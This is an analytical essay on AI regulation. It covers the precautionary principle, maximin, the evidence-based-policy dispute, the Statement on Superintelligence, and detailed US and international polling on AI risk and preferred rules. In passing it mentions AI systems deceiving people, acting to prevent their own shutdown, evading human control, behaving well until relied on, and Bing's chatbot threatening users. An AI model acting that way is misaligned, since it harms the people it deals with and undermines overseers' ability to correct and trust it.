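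Sunstein regards the weak version of the precautionary principle as obviously right, and useful mainly against people who demand certainty. He objects to the strong versions because he thinks they give no guidance when there are risks on every side. Suppose a regulator delays an AI model for six months because it might help a terrorist. The delay might also hold up a new drug, or a tool that finds flaws in hospital software. If a possible harm is enough to forbid something, the principle forbids both the release and the delay. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice only some of the risks. They feel losses from a new technology more keenly than the loss of benefits they have never had, they focus on how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is, and they overlook the side effects of regulation.

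This objection works against using precaution as a slogan, but it doesn't justify ignoring unlikely disasters. Sunstein writes that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths is worth a lot of money to eliminate. The expected toll is one death, so the threshold formula would allow spending no more than the value of preventing a single death. Sunstein seems to give catastrophes extra weight, as many people do, and the formula leaves this out.

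*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal argument for a duty to regulate AI, separates risks that scientists agree exist, risks whose likelihood is unclear, and risks whose existence they dispute. It places AI's threat to humanity's survival in the last group and concludes that the precautionary principle could still require regulation. This classification probably makes regulation look harder to justify than it is, because most researchers who give probabilities treat an AI catastrophe as possible and disagree about how likely it is.

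Tokson recommends a stricter approach called maximin, in which policymakers pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He relies partly on a survey in which, he writes, a majority of AI experts put the risk of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. In AI Impacts' survey, a bare majority gave that estimate under one wording of the question and a minority did under another. Maximin also doesn't easily justify the kind of modest rule that Tokson favors. If a testing rule removes a tenth of the risk, extinction is still the worst outcome, so someone who applies maximin strictly has no reason to prefer the rule to no rule.

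The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous, thought it suited situations in which probabilities are unreliable, some options could end intolerably, and people care little about the gains they would give up. The last condition is hard to meet with AI, because many people care a great deal about the medicine and wealth it might bring. Kaivanto (2025) notes in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that interest groups promote both principles in debates about AI. Neither principle removes the need to compare the harm a particular rule would prevent with the losses it would cause.

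### Which measures need the most agreement

Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, stronger evidence might justify making companies disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish process rules, which govern how developers work, from substantive rules, which limit what they may do with their systems. In food law, a nutrition label is a process rule and a ban on an ingredient is a substantive one. Casper and colleagues argue that uncertainty can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because process rules produce the missing information.

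The main proposals for AI can be put in rough order by how much experts have to agree on first.

| Measure | What experts need to agree on | What they can go on disputing |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety practices and test results | Which facts would help outsiders judge a model | Whether the model is dangerous |
| Incident reporting | What counts as a serious incident | Whether small incidents point to larger ones |
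| Liability for harm | How to establish, after the event, what caused it | How likely the harm was beforehand |
| Pre-release testing | Which tests measure a real danger | How often that danger would lead to disaster |
| Licensing | What test results imply about risk, so that a regulator can justify a refusal | The chance of catastrophe from AI as a whole |
| Ban | That the ban would reduce the danger, and by enough to outweigh the lost benefits | The exact size of the danger |

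The order is not strict, because the details of a measure affect how much agreement it needs. A duty to run tests and publish the results needs less agreement than a duty to pass them, because someone has to defend the pass mark. Casper and colleagues defend using computing power thresholds to decide which developers must register their models, since a badly chosen threshold would at worst create some unnecessary paperwork. If the same threshold determined who could release a model, they would want a careful cost-benefit analysis.

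Liability works well for ordinary accidents. It doesn't require agreement about forecasts, since a company that thinks its model is safe should expect to pay nothing. It is weakest for the risk of disaster, which experts disagree about most, because a company can't pay damages greater than its assets, and after the worst disasters there would be no court to sue in.

Economists often prefer a tax equal to the harm an activity is expected to cause. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that such a tax falls short of the best outcome when people hold different beliefs about the risk and the regulator can't observe what developers believe. In their model, the best policy has two stages. The regulator first decides whether an AI system can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial, then uses any trial results to decide whether to release or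 withdraw it. This approach is attractive when people disagree because a trial gives both sides evidence. However, it depends on the danger showing up in the trial, and some researchers worry about AI that behaves well until people rely on it.

### The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy"

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most advanced AI models. Newsom wrote that AI regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. That year, 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University called for "evidence-based AI policy". They argued that policymakers should adopt "highly committal" rules only when the evidence of risk meets a high standard.

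Casper and colleagues reply that this standard favors inaction, because the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Researchers neglect effects that are hard to measure. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Lawyers also advise companies against putting dangers in writing, because the documents could help an opponent in court. Governments that wait for evidence without requiring anyone to record it may wait a long time.

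Casper and colleagues also compare the call for evidence to the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They quote a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change and a 2024 letter from members of Congress against SB 1047, and ask readers to guess which is which. The three do sound alike, but the same demand for more evidence can be cynical when the evidence is already strong and reasonable when it isn't. Tobacco companies disputed a mass of data about people who were already ill, whereas nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 17 researchers had company ties that their article did not disclose. That is a fair criticism of the article but not of its argument, and some of the people who warn most loudly about AI also work for AI companies.

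Their positive proposal is stronger. They list 15 process rules, including registration of frontier models, reports on internal risk assessments, independent assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of these and the United States only one, a government institute that studies AI. They answer the worry that such reports will lead to heavier regulation by arguing that this would happen only if policymakers found the reports persuasive. They probably underrate the cost to small developers, but most of the rules apply only to frontier models, which few small developers build.

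By July 2025 the two camps had moved closer together. Bommasani, many of the same researchers and several new co-authors acknowledged that industries had used demands for evidence to block action. They recommended that governments make companies disclose more about their safety practices, encourage testing before release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. These are largely process rules. The camps still disagree about whether governments should impose costly limits before anyone has observed the harm.

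The researchers also suggested narrowing that gap by agreeing in advance on what evidence would trigger which response. A legislature could decide now that if independent testers find that a model gives novices substantial help with a pathogen, its developer must restrict access until it has fixed the problem. Even people who think this will never happen can vote alongside those who expect it next month, because they don't expect the rule to restrict anyone. They would still have to agree on the test, which would need to detect the danger early enough to be useful.

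### Scientific consensus as a condition for building

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories, who include Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, call for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. According to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the ban should stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build superintelligence safely and control it, and until the project has "strong public buy-in".

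The Statement reverses the usual burden of proof. In most debates about regulation, people who want a rule have to show a danger, and disagreement among experts counts against them. Under the Statement, developers would need experts to agree that superintelligence is safe, so disagreement would keep the ban in place. This is a version of the strongest form of the precautionary principle that also requires public consent.

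Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the proposal, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures. Medicine offers some support for this, since a company may not sell a new drug until it has shown that the drug is safe enough. But a drug regulator has the legal authority to decide based on trials of a particular product, even if some scientists object. The company can also run those trials on a few hundred volunteers. A developer that may not build superintelligence can't test it, so the evidence would have to come from weaker systems and from theory. Bengio thinks scientists must first work out how to design AI that is fundamentally incapable of harming people, so the prohibition would be permanent if they can't.

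It is also unclear how anyone would know that a consensus existed. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) finds no established process for reaching one on AI policy. It proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, create one modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which seeks agreement through discussion instead of voting and describes the remaining uncertainty in standard terms. Even with such a process, somebody would have to decide who counts as an expert and how much dissent a "broad" consensus can include. If a tenth of researchers could keep the ban in force, a small minority could veto the technology, but allowing more dissent would give AI companies a reason to fill the field with researchers who agree with them.

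Under the threshold formula, the case for the ban depends much more on how people value the loss than on which expert is right about the probability. Suppose, again for illustration, that a worldwide ban costs $20 trillion in lost benefits and removes 80 percent of the risk. With a loss of $100 trillion, the ban is worth having only if the risk is above 25 percent, which is higher than most experts' estimates. With a loss of $80 quadrillion, the figure used earlier for extinction, the threshold is about 0.03 percent, and nearly all experts should support the ban. These results assume that the ban is worldwide. If only the more careful countries obeyed it, the ban could increase the risk, making r negative.

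Another argument for the Statement does not depend on probabilities. One signatory argues in the essay *The perpetual technological cage* that unless there is global consensus on building superintelligence, everyone will share the risks but not the benefits. A company that endangers people without asking them wrongs them even if no harm results. This is the best reason for requiring public buy-in as well as scientific consensus, since scientists can't consent on other people's behalf. But people who are dying of diseases that superintelligence might cure have not consented to a ban either. The Statement requires public support for lifting the prohibition but does not specify how much is needed to impose it. The institute's own poll found that 64 percent of Americans wanted to wait for scientific agreement on safety, but that is not an endorsement of a particular law.

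Any such law would also have to define what it prohibits. The institute's announcement describes superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the introduction to the Statement describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" of them. A company could build a system that met the first definition but not the second, and the two sides would need experts to settle whether it had broken the law.

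## What people say about AI risk and the pace of development

The Statement on Superintelligence would lift its proposed ban only with "strong public buy-in", and surveys are the cheapest way to find out what the public thinks. Most of the detailed evidence comes from the United States, where pollsters agree that more people expect harm from AI than benefit, and that most think AI is developing too fast. It is harder to tell how firmly people hold these views, or how much they would give up to act on them.

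### Too fast, but how much too fast?

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8 percent too slowly. Another 27 percent thought the pace was about right, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Majorities of both Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) thought AI was developing too quickly.

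Pew Research Center had asked Americans a similar question in February. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent said too quickly, 19 percent about the right pace and 2 percent too slowly, but 16 percent were not sure. The "too quickly" share is almost the same in both polls, which is a good sign that the majority is real. Nearly all the unsure respondents seem to be people who would otherwise have called the pace right or too slow.

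But people who say "too fast" range from those who want companies to release models a little less often to those who want the laboratories closed. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, gave respondents four options for what US companies should do. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

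Pollsters can get larger majorities by making one option sound more sensible. In *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), Fox News reported that 8 in 10 voters favored a careful approach to managing AI's risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Few people oppose being careful, and voters who thought the country could be both careful and quick had to pick one.

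The most detailed survey about superintelligence is the one the Future of Life Institute commissioned in 2025, before it published its Statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the answers of 2,000 American adults surveyed between September 29 and October 5. The questions used the term "superhuman AI" for superintelligence. Sixty-four percent opposed developing it under current conditions, and 16 percent wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

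The 64 percent combines two groups who would want different laws. Thirty percent said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. The other 34 percent would allow it once there was confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. If scientists one day agreed that superintelligence was safe, the second group might support lifting a ban, but the first presumably would not.

Respondents also read a short briefing before they answered. It said that proponents expected enormous benefits, that critics warned of extreme risks, and that many AI researchers believe the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. A briefing is reasonable when most people have never thought about the subject, but this one did not mention how many researchers doubt the step would be that fast.

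### Is concern growing?

How people say they feel about AI depends partly on which answers a pollster offers. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys from 2026, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Ipsos and the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. In Pew's June survey of 3,488 adults, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the answer in between. When Quinnipiac made people choose between more harm and more good in March, 55 percent said harm and 34 percent said good. Many people who take a middle answer therefore lean towards optimism if they have to choose, but not enough to change which side is larger.

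Only repeated questions can show whether views have changed. In Pew's surveys, concerned people outnumbered excited people by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026, although Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026, nearly back to its 2023 level.

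In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives also rose, from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, as Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports. In September it was 53 percent. The Annenberg center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 people taking part both times. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that the share expecting a negative impact on the country over ten years fell from 42 to 39 percent, a change small enough to be chance. Most of the recent worsening therefore seems to have happened between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

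The same Annenberg respondents changed their minds much more about data centers. Opposition to building new ones nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent in about four months. People may find it easier to form a view about a particular building and its electricity bill than about AI's effect on the whole country.

There is no such trend for concern about extinction. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) quotes a March 2025 YouGov poll in which 37 percent were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. These figures don't show that concern doubled in 18 months, because the pollsters used different samples and questions, and a threat to survival is a weaker idea than the end of the human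 race.

### Which dangers worry people most

Annenberg asked how AI would affect 13 areas of life over the next ten years. The table shows eight of them.

| Area | Expect a negative impact | Expect a positive impact |
|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69% | 6% |
| Children's safety online | 61% | 11% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 12% |
| Accuracy of news and information online | 51% | 12% |
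| Environmental protection | 48% | 15% |
| Mental health (spring) | 48% | 17% |
| The economy (spring) | 38% | 19% |
| Medical research (spring) | 16% | 57% |

The figures marked "spring" come from the February–March survey and the rest from the June–July one, so small differences between rows mean little. But people clearly distinguish between uses of AI. More than half expect it to help medical research, so it is hard to attribute their other answers to a general dislike of the technology.

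Annenberg's list did not include extinction or loss of control, so it doesn't show where people would have ranked them. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. Roser concludes from this that most Americans believe the risk exists. That is probably right, but the answers don't show how large they think the risk is. An AI researcher who put the chance of extinction at 5 percent, the usual median in AI Impacts' survey, could truthfully answer "very concerned".

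When Quinnipiac asked people to compare dangers, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing so on their own. Experts in the Delphi study had similar priorities, and their most common top concern was weapons and cyberattacks. The public still takes loss of control seriously. CBS News found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

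The Future of Life Institute's survey is less useful for ranking dangers. It listed six risks of superhuman AI, and between 61 and 66 percent of respondents rated each one a good reason not to develop the technology. Human extinction got 66 percent, only one point more than the concentration of power in whoever creates the technology. Another 23 percent called extinction a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some of them may think extinction is too unlikely to matter, but others probably misread the scale and meant that extinction would be bad.

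### Differences between countries

Americans are more pessimistic about AI than people in many other countries. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, a majority of Americans call AI's impact on society today mixed, while 35 percent call it negative and 10 percent call it positive. Ipsos' 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Ipsos surveys people online, and its respondents in less wealthy countries tend to be more urban and better educated than the general population, which may exaggerate the regional difference.

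Gallup found a similar pattern and called it the "Paradox of the Worried West". Wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). Within the United States, however, only 29 percent of heavy users in Annenberg's summer survey expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54 percent of people who had not used it in the past month. People who dislike AI may avoid it, so this doesn't show that using AI reassures people. Something other than AI use must explain the pessimism in rich countries, perhaps that their office workers have more to lose.

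Pessimism about work is more widespread. A Pew survey of 37 countries found that more people expected AI to cause job losses than growth (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites a European Union survey in which more than 60 percent viewed AI and robots at work positively, while 84 percent wanted them carefully managed to protect privacy and transparency.

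Because of these differences, a worldwide rule that most Americans accepted, such as a ban on superintelligence, might have much less support in the other countries whose cooperation it would need.

### Who answers, and how

In a probability sample, a pollster picks people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as home addresses or telephone numbers. AP-NORC, Pew, Gallup and Annenberg recruit panels this way and then survey the members. In an opt-in sample, people sign up, often for small rewards, and the pollster weights their answers so that the mix of ages, races and so on matches the population. Weighting can't correct for a difference that nobody measured. For example, people who take online surveys for money may be more comfortable with technology than other people of the same age and education.

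For AI, the two methods have given roughly similar results. YouGov (2026), which uses an opt-in panel, found in March that 47 percent of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be negative and 16 percent positive. Annenberg's probability sample gave 42 and 17 percent at about the same time. The gap was larger on whether AI is moving too fast. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives YouGov's figure for May as 71 percent, compared with Pew's 63 and AP-NORC's 64.

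Opt-in samples are least reliable for rare opinions. Roser left these samples out of the comparison and gives an example. In one opt-in poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the question to its probability panel, the figure was 3 percent. Careless answers can inflate rare opinions in this way. If one respondent in ten clicks at random between two options, an opinion that 2 percent of people hold will appear to have 6.8 percent support, while one that 64 percent hold will appear to have 62.6 percent. So a poll with many careless respondents can still be nearly right about a large majority.

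Pollsters' published margins of error do not cover these problems. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a margin of 4.2 points for 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels, but a margin of error measures the error from random sampling, and these people had volunteered. The Future of Life Institute's survey gives 2.2 points, which is correct for an unweighted random sample of 2,000 people. AP-NORC interviewed slightly more people but reports a larger margin, 2.9 points, because its calculation includes the precision lost through weighting.

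Polls can also overstate agreement because some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll, 66 percent of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a compilation by a campaign group that favors regulation. Pew and AP-NORC also offered "too slowly" as an answer, and nearly the same percentage chose "too quickly". The tendency to agree therefore can't explain much of the majority, although it could matter more for statements about unfamiliar policies.

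### Do people have settled opinions about AI?

A respondent may also make up an opinion on the spot. The classic account is the political scientist Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On an abstract question about whether government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business, many people's answers changed as if at random. Converse concluded that these people had no real opinion but gave one out of politeness. Christopher Achen, another political scientist, later argued that vague questions caused much of the instability, since a person with a steady opinion can answer them differently each time.

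This seems likely to happen often with AI. In March 2026, 53 percent of Americans said they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about it, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). But Annenberg's repeat interviews suggest that most people do have some opinion. The correlation between a person's two answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency and 0 would mean no relationship. People were about as consistent in reporting how often they had used AI in the past month, which they should know (0.66). This is reassuring about the general direction of opinion, but it is much weaker evidence about views on licensing or computing thresholds, which most people have never had a reason to think about.

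The Future of Life Institute's survey does not establish whether better-informed people are more cautious about AI. Among respondents who scored high on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72 percent opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49 percent of those who scored low. However, the correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Someone who already feared AI would be more likely to get those right, so the quiz partly measured fear. Respondents who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more favorable to development than average, and they may be better informed than the high scorers.

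### Concern without much priority

People can worry about AI and still care more about other problems. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Fifty-seven percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. But respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Polls about AI alone can't measure these priorities, because respondents don't have to weigh AI against other problems. AP-NORC's respondents, for example, could call human control of AI extremely important without rating anything else lower.

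Trippenbach and colleagues want to build a public movement for AI regulation, and they tested which messages might help build one. In October 2025 they tested 18 short statements on 1,063 Americans, covering six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four statements each time. Jobs and children did best, and existential risk did worst overall. The paper's explanation is that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers they can't connect to their own lives.

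The test shows which messages people prefer, not whether a message works. A statement about extinction could rank last and still persuade many people to write to their representative, but the researchers did not track whether anyone did. Their focus groups also raise doubts about the winning theme, because people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The results also predate the 2026 warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have made loss of control seem less remote.

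Still, the test helps explain how 73 percent of a country can be concerned about human survival without treating it as urgent. This low priority makes regulation harder to pass, because politicians risk little by ignoring a majority that doesn't feel strongly, while companies that stand to lose billions from a rule will fight it. Concern is also weak evidence that people endorse regulation if they have never had to weigh it against other priorities.

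### Is the public only repeating the experts?

If people fear AI because they have heard researchers warn about it, their fear is not independent evidence that AI is dangerous. A legislator who added it to the experts' forecasts would be counting the same judgement twice. People's views on extinction have to depend partly on researchers, journalists or films, because nobody has experienced it.

The dates of the polls give some indication of how far the dependence goes. AP-NORC conducted its interviews shortly after leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. Those calls probably did not create the majority who said AI was moving "too fast", because Pew had already found 63 percent saying so in February. Most Republicans also said AI was moving too fast, even though President Trump opposed slowing it down. Earlier warnings may still have had an effect, since researchers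 have been issuing them for years.

Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after well-publicized statements by scientists. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news spread of teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Search data measure curiosity rather than opinion, but they suggest that people respond more to particular tragedies than to expert declarations.

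Party affiliation also influences opinion. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the shares were 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). Overall confidence hardly changed. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, and partisans are more likely to have reacted to this than to have learned opposite facts about AI.

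Researchers at the University of Maryland, Texas Tech and Stony Brook tested the influence of experts more directly in two experiments, reported in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026). They started from the gateway belief model, a theory from climate communication research. It holds that learning that scientists agree first changes people's estimate of that agreement, then their own beliefs, and finally their support for action. The AI experiments found this sequence. Messages about scientific consensus made people perceive more agreement, which went with more favorable beliefs about AI and more hope. Those beliefs and that hope went with more support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness.

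The effects on support were indirect, so they are less certain. Researchers can randomly assign who sees a message, but not who becomes hopeful after reading it, and hopeful people may differ from others in ways that also affect their support. The experiments were also about AI used for social good, and they did not test whether people become more willing to regulate AI when they hear that scientists consider it dangerous.

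To be honest about frontier AI, a government would have to tell the public that experts disagree. The closest well-known evidence on how people respond to such disagreement comes from environmental policy. In a 2014 survey experiment, the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even a modest minority of dissenting scientists lowered Americans' support for regulation. AI might be different, because disagreement about whether a technology could kill everyone may alarm people more than it reassures them. But if AI follows the same pattern, a government that describes the disagreement fairly, as the test of judgement requires, will make its rule less popular.

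Dependence on experts matters less for value judgements, because a voter who takes a 5 percent risk estimate from a researcher can still decide independently whether that risk is too high.

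## Which rules people choose, and whom they trust to make them

People who think AI is moving too fast may want different laws. Asking them about one law at a time won't show which they want most, because the same person can approve of safety tests, licenses and a ban. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely US voters, and 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. Only 21 percent of them preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to a set of safety standards. The answers don't strictly conflict, because the ban would also have covered systems more powerful than today's that fell short of human ability. But judging by the first figure alone would greatly overestimate support for a ban.

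### Standards, a ban or no regulation

A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between two stated options. The institute wrote three options for regulating AI. Under "no regulation", users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and the companies that make AI models would face no additional rules. Under the standards option, companies would have to build safeguards into their most advanced models, including safeguards that stop the models from helping to make bioweapons or from evading human control. The ban would make it illegal to build more powerful systems "for the time being", until more research had proved them safe.

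In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), voters compared these options two at a time. They compared three options for new data centers in their own community the same way.

| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| AI safety standards | Ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
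| Ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| No new data centers | Data centers without AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| No new data centers | Data centers with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% | 15% |
| Data centers with AI safeguards | Data centers without AI rules | 73% | 6% | 20% |

Standards beat each of the other options head to head, which makes them what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. Support for a ban depended on the alternative. Voters preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred standards to a ban by 66% to 21%, so a campaigner for a ban and an AI company opposed to one could each truthfully cite a favorable result. If the same people answered both questions, as they seem to have done, at most 21 of the 63 points came from voters who also preferred the ban to standards. At least two-thirds of the people who chose the ban over no regulation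 therefore either preferred standards to the ban or were unsure.

A poll quoted as support for a ban may therefore show only that people don't want AI companies to go unregulated. Quinnipiac's September poll fits this reading, because only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI when slowing down was also an option. Whoever sets the options also has power over the outcome. If a standards bill failed in committee and voters had to choose between a ban and no regulation, most would probably choose the ban, even though most would have preferred the standards.

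Support for keeping data centers out followed the same pattern. It fell from 57 to 38 percent when the alternative gained safeguards, although the wording of the ban stayed the same. The fall is surprising because the safeguards were rules for AI systems and help for displaced workers, which would not address electricity bills, water or noise. Some voters may have supported the ban to object to unregulated AI.

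The institute overstates one of these results. It writes that 72 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans accept a local data center that comes with safeguards, but the only alternative in that pairing was a data center without AI rules. People who wanted no data center had to pick one of the two or say they were unsure. When respondents could refuse the data center, 44 percent of Democrats accepted it and 44 percent refused, while 54 percent of Republicans accepted it.

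### What the options leave out

The institute wrote the questions, ran the survey itself, and titled its report *The AI Safety Majority*. It published the full wording, so readers can check how it posed each choice. The report says that most of the policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection. Some did, but the three choices between standards, a ban and no regulation don't mention any drawbacks.

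The standards option also implies that the safeguards would work, but experts disagree about whether anyone can reliably stop a very advanced model from evading human control. A voter who learned this might switch to the ban. Another, who learned that many forecasters think a catastrophe is very unlikely, might decide that the standards weren't worth the trouble. The "no regulation" option is also easy to beat, since many opponents of new AI laws would still hold companies to existing laws on fraud or defective products.

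Other questions in the survey did state objections, and majorities still supported the rules. After reading that a formal safety review could create red tape, slow innovation and give officials too much control, 65 percent supported one and 19 percent opposed it. Respondents supported a bill requiring safety tests before release by 71 to 13 percent, and government testing for national security risks by 59 to 23 percent. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), a University of Maryland project, similarly found that among 1,202 adults, majorities in both parties were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation but still favored five proposals before Congress for regulating AI.

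These answers come closer to meeting the test of endorsement than support for "more regulation" does, because respondents saw the case against each rule. But "slow innovation" is vague. Nobody told them, for example, that a particular drug might arrive a year later, or asked how long a delay they would accept.

The institute's margin of error is 4.2 points. A simple random sample of 1,007 people would have a smaller one, 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,007), or 3.1 points. The difference presumably reflects precision lost through weighting. Squaring the ratio of the two margins gives about 1.85, so these 1,007 voters provide as much information as about 545 randomly chosen ones. A value of 1.85 is not unusual, since the summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which used a probability sample, has a value of 1.67.

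Neither margin covers any bias from the institute's use of opt-in panels. In 2023, the institute paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions and got similar results, but YouGov also uses an opt-in panel. None of these doubts could overturn a result of 78 to 8. The 47 to 38 result on data centers is much less certain, because the margin of error on that nine-point lead is almost eight points before counting any panel bias.

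### What matters more, the aim or the author?

In a conjoint experiment, researchers vary the parts of each package at random, so they can tell which parts people like. They couldn't tell this from a choice between two fixed packages. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment run in December 2025 with 14,239 people recruited through online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States.

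The eight invented proposals differed in three ways. Each aimed either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation, came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before seeing the pairs for each area, they read a short text on AI's benefits and risks there. They picked one proposal from each pair and rated both on a seven-point scale.

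Because the features varied at random, safety proposals differed systematically from innovation proposals only in their aim. People chose the safety proposals 12 percentage points more often, so the aim must have been the reason. One proposal in each pair had to win, so people chose safety proposals about 56 percent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 percent. These figures include the roughly 43 percent of pairs in which both proposals had the same aim and it could not affect the choice. Where the aims differed, the safety proposal must have won about 61 percent of the time.

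The other two preferences were about a quarter as large. People chose government authorities over technology firms, and international rules over national ones, by about three points each. Lundgren and Tallberg found little sign that one preference depended on another, such as people wanting safety rules only if a government wrote them. Their results imply that the average respondent would choose a safety rule written by technology firms over an innovation rule written by a government. The purpose of a rule mattered more than whether a government or a firm wrote it, but the experiment did not offer rules written by independent experts or citizens.

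The averages also conceal differences between countries.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or technology firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Technology firms, slightly | International |
| China | Safety, but possibly by chance | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
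| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| Britain | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

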